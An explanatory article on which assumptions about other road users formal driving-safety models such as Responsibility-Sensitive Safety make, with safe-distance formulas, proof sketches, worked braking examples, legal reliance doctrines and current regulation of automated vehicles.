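# Reasonable Worst-Case Assumptions about Other Road Users in Formal Driving Models

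## What must a formal driving model assume about other drivers?

A formal driving model is a set of mathematical rules for an automated vehicle, together with a proof that a vehicle obeying them will not cause a collision under stated conditions. Such models are appealing partly because demonstrating safety through road testing takes so much driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the fatal accident rate of human drivers at about one per million hours and argued that society would want the rate for machines to be a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that lower rate on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

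The three authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and their paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe distances and required responses. RSS concerns driving decisions. It assumes that hardware and software work, and the authors handle sensing errors separately. Engineers call the automated vehicle under analysis the ego vehicle. Other road users are all the nearby drivers, riders and pedestrians, whom the ego vehicle does not control. A model's behavioral assumptions are its premises about what these people will not do.

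### The boxed-in car

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a busy highway, with one car ahead, one behind and one on each side. If the driver on the left swerves into it, it has no room to escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. No action is absolutely safe in this position, including braking and doing nothing. They equate banning such positions with "staying in the parking lot", because every highway with more than two lanes leads to them.

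Researchers working on other methods also accept that a single vehicle cannot guarantee absolute safety by its own behavior. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) say so in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, give the example that any driver can run into the back of an automated vehicle.

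So the statement "whatever the others do, there will be no collision" is false on an ordinary highway, and better sensors or faster computers will not make it true. A proof can only guarantee that there will be no collision as long as the others stay within some set of behaviors, which the modeler has to choose. Real drivers will often fall outside a set that is too small, while a set that is too large leaves the ego vehicle with no provably safe action, or only useless ones such as staying parked.

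Hasuo (2022) compares the assumptions to contracts in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a logician's introduction to the model. Each road user keeps to them and may count on the others to do the same, so the same principle is both an assumption about other road users and an obligation on the ego vehicle. Some exclusions don't rest on such a contract, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that strikes the car in front and stops it instantly. The model excludes this case because nobody would hold the following car responsible.

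### From the duty of care to five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, to decide which behaviors a model may leave out. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which requires anyone doing something that could hurt others to take reasonable care. The researchers point out that no one could drive at all while preparing for the extreme worst case from everyone nearby, so drivers prepare for a reasonable worst case. Drivers allow for hard braking by the car ahead, but not for a pedestrian leaping off the sidewalk into the road at any moment. RSS is an attempt to express these expectations mathematically, and the researchers present it as one interpretation of the duty of care.

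"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three goals for its interpretation of the legal duty to drive carefully. The interpretation should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the law, and the paper also aims to prove that there would be no accidents if everybody followed it. It should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not block traffic or confuse the people around it. It should also be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can prove that a given car complies without tracing every harmless-looking action to its remote consequences. The usefulness goal makes the assumptions milder than the physical worst case. For example, a rule that a car changing lanes must never cause anyone else to adjust would be a valid reading of "careful", but the paper rejects it because in most societies a car that followed it would hold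 up traffic.

The legal standard of care provides the idea of a reasonable worst case but no values for acceleration or braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the standard as open to interpretation, dependent on social norms and subject to change as courts decide cases. They look to regulators for the values.

RSS formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. *Do not hit someone from behind.* A following car keeps enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes hard.
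2. *Do not cut in recklessly.* A car that moves sideways leaves the others enough room to respond.
3. *Right of way is given, not taken.* Having priority does not entitle a car to drive into somebody who has failed to yield.
4. *Be careful where visibility is limited.* A car allows for road users whom a building or a parked truck may be hiding.
5. *Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.* Somebody else's mistake does not excuse the ego vehicle from braking or steering clear.

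The third and fifth rules of RSS already allow for bad driving by others, and the ego vehicle is meant to compensate for "reasonable" mistakes. The proofs still need limits on what other road users do, as the formula behind the first rule shows.

### The safe following distance

Take a single lane with two cars going the same way, the ego vehicle behind. In the worst case that RSS admits, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as an assumed limit allows. The ego vehicle needs some time to respond and may even be speeding up in the meantime. It then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the smallest gap that avoids a collision is

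$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; D_{\text{respond}} + D_{\text{stop}} - D_{\text{front}}\right)$$

so that a negative result counts as zero. The first distance is what the ego vehicle covers while responding:

$$D_{\text{respond}} = \rho\left(v_r + \frac{\rho}{2}\,a_{\max,\text{accel}}\right)$$

The second is its braking distance from the speed that it has reached by then:

$$D_{\text{stop}} = \frac{(v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho)^2}{2\,a_{\min,\text{brake}}}$$

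The last term is the braking distance of the front car:

$$D_{\text{front}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\max,\text{brake}}}$$

It comes off the total because that car also moves forward before it stops. The example values below are ones that Hasuo quotes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Which car | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | current speed of the rear car | ego vehicle | varies |
| $\rho$ | response time | ego vehicle | 0.3 s |
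| $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ | hardest acceleration during the response time | ego vehicle | 2 m/s² |
| $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ | least braking that the rear car must then apply | ego vehicle | 4 m/s² |
| $v_f$ | current speed of the front car | other driver | varies |
| $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ | hardest braking assumed of the front car | other driver | 8 m/s² |

Four of the six quantities describe the ego vehicle, and its makers can measure them or design the vehicle to meet them. Sensors can measure the front car's speed. Only $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ is an assumption about another person's conduct. The ego vehicle cannot determine exactly how hard the car ahead can brake, and the assumed limit may be lower than what that car can physically do.

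With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the example values give a gap of about 70 meters. This is the 9 meters the ego vehicle covers while responding plus the 117 meters it covers while braking, minus the 56 meters the front car covers while braking. If the designers could commit the ego vehicle to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would shrink to 31 meters. In an overview of its standard on such assumptions, the engineering association IEEE (2022) cites a German regulation that puts the hardest braking by vehicles ahead at 10 m/s². Using this more cautious figure instead of 8 lengthens the original gap to 81 meters.

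Raising the limit until no car could exceed it would require longer gaps. As $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ goes to infinity, the last term of the formula, which contains the front car's speed, goes to zero. The ego vehicle then needs the same gap behind a car doing 108 km/h as behind a parked truck. In the example, that gap is 126 meters, or more than four seconds of driving. A lane of five-meter cars at 108 km/h can carry about 1,440 vehicles an hour with 70-meter gaps and about 820 with 126-meter gaps, even if nobody cuts into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the extreme setting "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They describe the choice of parameters as a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness, since a higher limit covers more of what drivers really do but requires more defensive driving.

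RSS needs more than this single assumption when the ego vehicle has traffic on other sides. With a car behind, the roles in the formula swap, and the ego vehicle relies on the rear driver to respond within $\rho$, accelerate no harder than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ in the meantime and then brake at no less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. When two cars approach head-on in one lane, RSS computes the safe distance by assuming that both will brake and that the one on the wrong side will brake harder. When cars are side by side, each may drift toward the other with limited acceleration during the response time, but must then stop that movement before the gap falls below a small margin.

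RSS treats a situation as dangerous when two road users are closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in adjacent lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger as long as they keep a safe sideways distance. Once a situation is dangerous, the model prescribes a proper response, which is to brake or stop moving sideways as the safe-distance formulas assume.

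### Numerical bounds and structural assumptions

Limits such as $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ are numerical bounds, which set a maximum or minimum for a quantity such as speed, acceleration, braking or response time. The following-distance proof also relies on a structural assumption, a premise about which rules other people follow. It assumes that the front car will not drive backward. Other structural assumptions are that drivers stay on the road, travel in the proper direction for their lane and yield when they must.

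Koschi and Althoff list both kinds, with a source for each. Their limit on acceleration comes from the physics of tire grip. The bans on reversing, leaving the road and taking somebody else's priority, and the duty to keep a safe distance behind the ego vehicle, come from the international convention on road traffic. The speed limit falls between the two kinds because it is a legal rule that they multiply by an adjustable factor of at least one. For example, a factor of 1.2 on a 50 km/h street allows for drivers doing 60 km/h.

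A modeler who wants more caution can adjust a numerical bound gradually, with each step requiring the ego vehicle to keep some extra distance. Most structural assumptions, however, are either on or off, so Koschi and Althoff represent the bans on reversing, leaving the road and taking priority as switches. If the model drops the assumption that oncoming drivers keep to their own lanes, a head-on collision becomes possible whenever vehicles meet on a two-lane road, and a modest increase in following distance cannot compensate for that.

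IEEE 2846-2022, the standard behind the overview above, sets out a minimum list of limits that developers must consider. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) lists them. Speed and acceleration each have a maximum lengthwise and sideways. Braking has a maximum, which matters for a car ahead, and a minimum, which matters for a car behind. The remaining limits cover heading angle, how fast the heading changes, how far a road user wanders from side to side within a lane, and response time. Only some limits apply in any one scenario. When driving behind another vehicle, only maximum braking applies, while nine apply when a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk. Each limit is written as an inequality with a symbol instead of a number, and developers must find and justify values that count as "reasonably foreseeable".

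According to IEEE (2026), an amendment published in May 2026 adds scenarios and types of road user to the standard, and the working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. The standard does not cover perception or prediction errors, and IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

Since the list consists of quantities of motion, IEEE makes its structural assumptions in the scenario descriptions. In the scenario for driving alongside another road user, that road user "stays in its path", which does not cross the ego vehicle's path. But for intersections with a clear view, IEEE notes that others may violate the right of way, for instance by going against a signal. Koschi and Althoff's priority constraint, when switched on, excludes such violations. Two models can therefore both be presented as covering lawful and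 foreseeable traffic when only one allows for a driver who runs a red light.

### Reachable sets

Whereas RSS calculates how far apart two cars must be, Koschi and Althoff compute the reachable set of each other road user, meaning all the positions and speeds that user could have at a future time under given limits. The ego vehicle's planned path is safe if it never touches the space covered by any of these sets. If only acceleration is limited, a car's possible positions form a disc around the point it would reach at constant velocity. The disc's radius is half the acceleration limit times the square of the elapsed time. With a limit of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 meters after one second, which is more than the width of a typical lane, and 36 meters after three. On a busy road, such discs soon leave the ego vehicle no free space, as with the boxed-in car.

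The remedy is to exclude illegal behavior. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes computing the space that other cars could occupy and then removing the regions that break traffic rules. On a road with a no-passing sign, the second step removes the futures in which the other car overtakes. The remaining space supports a guarantee that Koschi and Althoff call legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle will not cause an accident as long as others do only what the specification treats as acceptable. Naumann and colleagues see the same idea of responsibility here as in RSS, because the other road user alone would be to blame for the excluded behavior.

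This method starts with every motion that is physically possible and uses traffic rules only to exclude some of them. If the modelers forget a rule, the predicted sets are too large and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously than it needs to. Each rule they include creates a risk, because it removes futures that a real driver could still bring about. Newer systems built on reachable sets have the same limitation. *SanDRA* (2025), which combines decisions by a large language model with a reachable-set check, guarantees freedom from collision only if others behave according to the assumed traffic rules and modeling assumptions.

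## What does the proof still guarantee when another driver breaks an assumption?

RSS has two conditional guarantees, each a proof that no collision occurs as long as certain assumptions about behavior hold. The guarantees are easy to confuse, but they depend on different people's conduct.

The car-following theorem guarantees that, when two cars share a lane, an ego vehicle that responds properly to dangerous situations will never run into the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ and does not drive backward. The utopia theorem guarantees that there are no collisions if all road users respond properly at all times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use "utopia" to mean a road without accidents.

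The premise of the utopia theorem is false if even one driver cuts in recklessly, however many miles away. The car-following theorem does not depend on that driver, and it holds even if the driver directly ahead is speeding or texting, as long as the car ahead stays within its two limits. So in today's mixed traffic, the utopia theorem never strictly applies, while the car-following theorem applies most of the time.

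Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, extend RSS to turns at intersections. Under their lemma, there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules. They do not try to prove that all vehicles comply, but they defend the assumption as realistic because the rules are simple enough to serve as contracts and standards, a safety mechanism inside a vehicle can enforce them, and the rules for pedestrians are as mild as not jumping onto a highway. Hasuo, a co-author of that paper, had earlier called it unrealistic to expect a world without accidents, since human drivers may not follow the rules. Enforcement does not resolve this concern, because it covers only the vehicles that carry such a mechanism.

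The car-following theorem needs to assume little about the other driver because it only requires that driver to refrain from something, whereas the head-on proof requires both drivers to brake. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked both cases with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems mixing software decisions with physical motion. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s, and each may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and must then brake at 6 m/s². The safe distance is 94 meters. If the oncoming driver keeps going at 20 m/s instead, the cars meet after about 2.6 seconds at a closing speed of 28 m/s, even though the ego vehicle has done everything RSS requires.

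### The inductive proof

The proof of the car-following theorem divides the drive into stretches of time and shows that none of them contains a collision.

1. *The ego vehicle is standing still.* It has not yet hit anyone from behind. RSS forbids a stopped car to start while the situation is dangerous, so the gap is safe when the ego vehicle moves off.
2. *It drives with a safe gap.* Cars do not jump from place to place, so these two cannot touch unless the gap first shrinks below the safe distance. If that never happens, there is no collision.
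3. *The gap becomes too short.* At the moment when this begins, the gap still equals the safe distance for the current speeds. The ego vehicle now makes its proper response, and the safe distance is long enough for it to stop without touching the car ahead, even if that car brakes at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ all the while.
4. *The danger ends.* Either the gap becomes safe again and the argument returns to step 2, or the ego vehicle comes to a stop and the argument returns to step 1.

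Each round adds another stretch without a collision, so the argument covers a drive of any length.

The proof uses the limit on the front car's braking only at step 3. It needs the ban on reversing throughout, since a car that rolls backward can hit an ego vehicle that has already stopped. Step 2 also makes a less obvious assumption, that no third car moves into the gap. The single-lane setting excludes this, and on roads with more lanes RSS relies on its rule against reckless cutting in.

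Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if another driver brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident." The assumptions can fail without anyone deciding to break a rule. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists examples such as a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the car ahead, an icy hill that sends that car sliding backward, and a cargo spill that changes the road's grip. It also lists overheated or wet brakes on the ego vehicle that deliver less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$.

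If the ego vehicle avoids a collision when another driver breaks an assumption, the guarantee applies again once the ego vehicle has restored a safe gap. This is because the proof can start from any moment at which the gap is safe.

### When the car ahead brakes too hard

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle has a response time of 0.5 s. It may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Its designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case under these assumptions, the ego vehicle covers 15.25 meters while responding, reaches 31 m/s and needs another 80.1 meters to stop. The front car needs 56.25 meters to stop, so the required gap is about 39.1 meters.

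Now the front car brakes at 10 m/s². It stops within 45 meters, which takes away 11.25 meters that the ego vehicle was counting on. In the worst case, the ego vehicle has 68.8 meters left for braking instead of the 80.1 that it needs, and its speed at impact is

$$\sqrt{31^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 68.8} \approx 11.6 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 42 km/h. The front car has already been stationary for most of a second.

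But the worst case also includes pessimistic assumptions about the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle was holding its speed when the front car braked, and then braked at 8 m/s², it would need 71.25 meters in total to stop. It has 84.1 meters, so it stops with 12.8 meters to spare. The table repeats the calculation for other violations with the same starting gap.

| Braking of the front car | Ego vehicle accelerates, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Ego vehicle holds its speed, then brakes at 8 m/s² |
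|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (the assumed limit) | stops with nothing to spare | stops with 24.1 m to spare |
| 9 m/s² | impact at 8.7 m/s | stops with 17.8 m to spare |
| 10 m/s² | impact at 11.6 m/s | stops with 12.8 m to spare |
| 12 m/s² | impact at 15.0 m/s | stops with 5.3 m to spare |
| stops dead, as against a boulder | impact at 26.0 m/s | impact at 22.7 m/s |

The proof guarantees safety only if the other car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Strauss and Mitsch proved that worst-case behavior leads to a collision from any gap smaller than the distance formula requires. The same is true if the other car brakes harder than the limit. Even at 8.1 m/s², the ego vehicle is 0.7 meters short of the distance it needs in the worst case, and it hits the other car at 2.9 m/s. The impact speed rises with the square root of the missing distance, so even a small breach causes a noticeable bump.

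The physical margin in the right-hand column shrinks gradually as the front car brakes harder, and it lasts until the front car brakes at about 14 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The margin exists because the formula assumes that the ego vehicle will accelerate at the wrong moment and then brake gently. Designers who remove these pessimistic assumptions to get shorter gaps also remove the margin. If they could commit the ego vehicle to holding its speed and then braking at 8 m/s², the formula would require a gap of only 15 meters. At that gap, a front car braking at 10 m/s² would cause a collision with a speed difference of about 9 m/s.

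When another driver breaks an assumption, the proof no longer guarantees that the passengers will avoid a collision, but it still supports an inference about fault. Theَorem "if the assumptions hold, there is no collision" stays true when an assumption fails, whether or not the cars crash. It therefore implies that if the ego vehicle responded properly and still ran into the car ahead, that car must have exceeded its braking limit or moved backward. RSS uses this principle to assign responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly.

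### The duty to take evasive action

For those passengers, RSS has its fifth rule, on avoiding accidents that others would cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the rule into a duty that arises when three conditions hold together:

- The situation between the ego vehicle and another car is dangerous.
- The other car has failed to respond properly since the danger began.
- The ego vehicle has a legal evasive maneuver available.

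When another driver does something the model excludes, the ego vehicle must predict that driver's motion to decide whether a maneuver would work. RSS uses naive prediction, which projects the other car's motion from its current position, speed and acceleration, holding the acceleration constant. Under this prediction, a braking car keeps braking at the same rate until it stops, and then stays where it is. A car drifting sideways at a steady speed keeps drifting at that speed.

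An evasive maneuver is a plan for a set period that, if the other car moves as forecast, avoids a collision and ends the dangerous situation. For example, if a car in the next lane keeps drifting toward the ego vehicle when it should have straightened out, the ego vehicle can brake, move away sideways, or both.

The maneuver is legal if it begins in accordance with the ego vehicle's proper response to every other road user and stays within the model's limits on acceleration and braking. The ego vehicle therefore may not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, even if it physically can, because the driver behind relies on the same limit.

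In the example above, the front car's braking at 10 m/s² counts as a failure to respond properly. Under naive prediction, it keeps braking at that rate until it stops. The ego vehicle still accelerates for half a second, but if it then brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it stops with 8.8 meters to spare, so the duty prevents the 11.6 m/s impact. If the front car brakes at 13 m/s², legal braking is no longer enough and the ego vehicle has to swerve. If there is also a car alongside and no shoulder, the ego vehicle has no legal maneuver left, and the duty no longer applies.

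Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only a "best effort" to avoid an accident when another driver breaks the rules. They did not want cars to cause one accident while escaping another, or to have to crawl in order to avoid every accident. They point out that the proof of the utopia theorem still holds with this duty added. That offers little reassurance, because the theorem assumes everyone complies, and then the duty never arises. No theorem states that an evasive maneuver will succeed when someone doesn't comply.

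The forecast is also milder than the worst case used to calculate the ordinary safe distance. Under naive prediction, a driver braking at 4 m/s² keeps braking at that rate, although the same driver could brake harder a moment later. The escape maneuver in RSS is therefore based on a fairly optimistic assumption about a driver who has just behaved badly. The ordinary proper response still applies, and the ego vehicle must look for a new maneuver if the other car changes course, but it may have less room each time.

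Sometimes the ego vehicle learns of the danger too late to avoid it. In one case Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, it is following another car at a safe distance when that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a vehicle stopped in the lane. The ego vehicle must swerve too if it can, but if there is a car beside it, it may hit the stopped vehicle.

The ego vehicle could rule this out only by always leaving room to stop for an obstacle hidden by the car ahead. At 30 m/s this takes 45 meters, even with strong braking at 10 m/s² and no response time, and the researchers remark that ordinary highway drivers often keep much less. RSS instead lets the ego vehicle assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption fails, fault also becomes harder to infer, because the driver who broke the rule has swerved clear and the researchers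 concede that it is not obvious who is responsible for a crash between the other two vehicles.

The duty is also difficult to implement. *ad-rss-lib Realization*, part of the documentation for Intel's open-source RSS library, explains that the library does not initiate evasive maneuvers because it cannot determine whether a maneuver would send the car into an obstacle or off the road. It only restricts movement in the dangerous direction and leaves the vehicle's planning software free to find a better escape. The project page, *ad rss lib*, lists evasive maneuvers among the parts of RSS that the release does not implement. In the worked example, RSS restrictions of this kind would require braking at 6 m/s², and any harder braking would be up to the planning software.

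In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) make the swerve part of the proof itself. They calculate how much distance a car needs if it can steer into a free lane or shoulder, which at higher speeds is less than it needs for braking alone. Their theorem has the form of the utopia theorem, since it requires all vehicles to keep the new distance and follow the rest of RSS. It also assumes that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time, and that none returns to its old lane once it has moved clear of it.

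A frightened driver could easily do both. Because De Iaco and colleagues rely on swerving to shorten the gap, swerving is no longer a reserve for when an assumption fails. A car following at their distance has less room to brake if the neighboring lane turns out to be occupied.

### Collisions while both cars are still braking

Koopman and colleagues found that the RSS distance formula can give too short a gap even when the other driver breaks no assumption. They did this work in a joint project with Intel, which also funded it. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest and requires the ego vehicle to stop behind the other. If the ego vehicle has much better brakes, its calculated path can pass through the front car and still end behind it, so the formula accepts a gap at which the cars would collide.

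Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 35 m/s, approaches a truck travelling at 25 m/s. The truck can brake at no more than 4 m/s², the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² or more, and the response time and acceleration are as before. The original formula gives a safe distance of 20.6 meters. From that distance, in the worst case, the ego vehicle hits the truck while both are still moving, with a speed difference of about 7 m/s.

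The gap in such a case is smallest when the two speeds become equal. Koopman and colleagues therefore add up how much the gap shrinks until then. Let $u$ be the speed difference at the end of the response time:

$$u = v_r - v_f + (a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\,\rho$$

With their expression for the moment of equal speed filled in, the distance needed is

$$d_{\text{mid}} = (v_r - v_f)\,\rho + \frac{(a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2\,(a_{\min,\text{brake}} - a_{\max,\text{brake}})}$$

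The first two terms are how much the gap shrinks during the response time, and the last is how much it shrinks afterward, until the speeds match. The corrected safe distance is the larger of $d_{\text{mid}}$ and the original $d_{\min}$. For the truck it is 26.9 meters. The correction applies only if the ego vehicle is faster than the front car at the end of the response time and brakes harder than the front car.

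Cars that start at equal speeds can also need a larger following distance than the original formula gives. Koopman and colleagues calculate a case in which both cars travel at 25 m/s, the front car brakes at no more than 0.3 g, and the ego vehicle brakes at 0.4 g or more. They find that the ego vehicle needs 5.2 meters, while the original formula gives zero.

This does not refute the car-following theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume within their proof that $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is smaller than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, so that the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. This assumption, which Hasuo calls "crucial", ensures that the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Strauss and Mitsch include it as an explicit condition in their computer-checked version. With the usual values, such as 6 and 8 m/s² in the worked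 example, the condition holds and the original formula is correct. The danger is that engineers will use the formula without the condition, which could easily happen if they shortened the gaps by assigning trucks a lower braking limit or by crediting the ego vehicle with its full braking power.

Before RSS appeared, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had already covered such collisions in a proof in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check every possible order of stopping positions, assuming zero reaction time. If the ego vehicle would stop short of the front car's present position, there is no collision. If it would stop at or beyond the front car's final position, a collision is certain. If it would stop between those two positions, the cars collide exactly when the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner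 than the front car, and the gap is no larger than the square of the speed difference divided by twice the difference in braking. With zero response time, $d_{\text{mid}}$ reduces to the same expression.

Koopman and colleagues omit from their stated conditions the requirement that the ego vehicle would stop before the front car. Without it, the correction can give far too long a distance when the two cars brake almost equally well. For example, suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s, with the earlier response time and acceleration, and the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle guarantees 8.1. The front car stops first, so the original formula is right and 18.3 meters are enough. The corrected formula gives 126 meters because it calculates the gap at a moment of equal speed that would come only after both cars had stopped. The error is on the safe side, but it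 would make the ego vehicle keep nearly seven times the distance it needs.

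## What makes behavior "reasonably foreseeable"?

The braking limit of 8 m/s² in the worked examples is a choice, and engineers usually defend such limits by saying that anything beyond them is not "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE defines the phrase as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition sets no minimum rate, and even an event that happens once in ten million stops has a measurable rate if enough cars are recording.

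People use "reasonably foreseeable" in three senses. Behavior can be foreseeable because the law expects a careful driver to be ready for it, because it is common in traffic data, or because a vehicle following the model can allow for it and still drive at a useful speed. The third sense strongly influences the values used in models, such as the RSS limit on braking, although it isn't part of the phrase's ordinary meaning.

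### A speeding driver at a blind junction

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to pull out of a side street onto a road with a 50 km/h limit. A bend hides everything more than 100 meters away, and the ego vehicle needs five seconds to get clear. Its designers do not want to rely on approaching drivers braking. A car that comes around the bend as the ego vehicle sets off will arrive after 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h, 6 seconds at 60 and 3.6 seconds at 100. The ego vehicle can therefore get clear in time if the car is traveling at up to 72 km/h. If its designers assume a higher speed, it can never pull out unless it can creep forward for a better view.

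In law, someone pulling out may generally expect others to obey the limit, so the starting point for what is foreseeable on this road is 50 km/h. But if one driver in 10,000 does 100 km/h and 5,000 cars pass each day, it happens every other day on average, a measurable rate that may make that speed foreseeable too. A model that allows for 100 km/h is useless at this junction, so the designers will be tempted to assume a maximum of 72 km/h. That figure comes from the position of the bend and the ego vehicle's acceleration, not from how people drive.

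Courts have trouble with such cases too. In an Austrian case in the legal database JUSLINE, a driver looked left before pulling out and could see only the glow of an approaching BMW's headlights. The BMW was well over the speed limit. The trial court split the fault equally, since one driver had failed to yield and the other was speeding. The appeal court found no failure to yield, because the driver pulling out did not have to anticipate the BMW's speed. In California, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Walk like it's safe*, it is "often unclear" whether a pedestrian must anticipate that a motorist will speed.

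### The right to rely on others

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025), a jury instruction for negligence cases, everyone has a right to expect others to use reasonable care and obey the law. The right ends when a person "knows, or should know" that someone else will not do so. A 1964 decision that the Council quotes also denies this right to people who are themselves careless.

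This rule does not give engineers a limit, because it depends on what is foreseeable. As another decision in the Council's notes states, a defendant is not liable for harm caused by a third party's negligence or crime unless the third party's conduct was foreseeable. When the evidence points both ways, a jury decides after the event whether the defendant should have anticipated the conduct in the particular circumstances. But an engineer needs a number beforehand for a whole fleet.

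Under a "should know" standard, a company may also have to anticipate more than a private driver would. If a fleet has recorded hundreds of drivers running the light at one junction, its operator has good reason to expect more drivers to do so. The more data a developer collects, the harder it may be to claim that it was relying on others to obey the law.

In German-speaking countries, the corresponding rule is the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of reliance. *Strafrecht Besonderer Teil* (1981), an East German criminal law textbook, gives the wording of that country's supreme court: every road user may trust that the others are aware of their duties and will behave accordingly. The textbook's reason is that traffic could not flow if the law obliged everyone, at all times, to allow for every conceivable breach by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make almost the same argument for a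 moderate braking limit. The legal right to rely on others is thus partly a judgment about how much caution is compatible with flowing traffic, so a developer who appeals to both the law and traffic flow is to some extent using the same argument twice.

German law, like California's, withdraws the right when another road user is visibly breaking the rules. It also makes exceptions for children. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1968), held that drivers may not rely on the principle with a nine-year-old, because children who are playing or scuffling easily forget to be careful. California has a separate jury instruction on the duty of care owed to children.

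Drivers may have to allow for children they cannot see. DGUV's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* reports a 1993 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on the road sign that warns of children. Under the ruling, a driver who passes the sign must allow for children suddenly entering the road, at any time of day, and must be ready to brake and slow down if necessary. Other warnings require less caution. In a 2012 case that DGUV also reports, an appeal court in Saarland held that drivers on a road with a 70 km/h limit and a sign warning of dangerous junctions must pay closer attention, but need not drive well below the limit without concrete signs of danger.

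To follow these rulings, a formal model would need assumptions that change with the person and the place. The limit on how suddenly a pedestrian may step into the road would differ between an adult and a nine-year-old, and would change near a sign warning of children. The ego vehicle would therefore have to estimate ages. It could also assume lawful conduct only until there was evidence against it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes using the law in prediction both to assume that others will comply and to watch for signs that they will not. It notes that planning software usually relies on predictions of compliance, so a simple system may not be ready for a driver who runs a stop sign.

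### The competent and careful driver

Regulators of automated vehicles have mostly specified how well the ego vehicle must drive, rather than which behavior it should expect from other road users. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems requires a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". A UN forum approved the draft in June 2026. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the treaty procedure takes longer. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries that the draft, provisionally Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. As of December 2026 it is therefore not in force, and it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States belongs to a different agreement, with a parallel global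 regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that such a regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

The UN text does not define the competent and careful driver in numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the accompanying guidance, under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behavior, or combine methods, with no approach presumed better than the others.

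Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same standard, worded as "careful and competent". In the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, ministers explain that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition. The draft sets no numerical target, partly because the first deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

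Other countries have tried to be more concrete. The UK government reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

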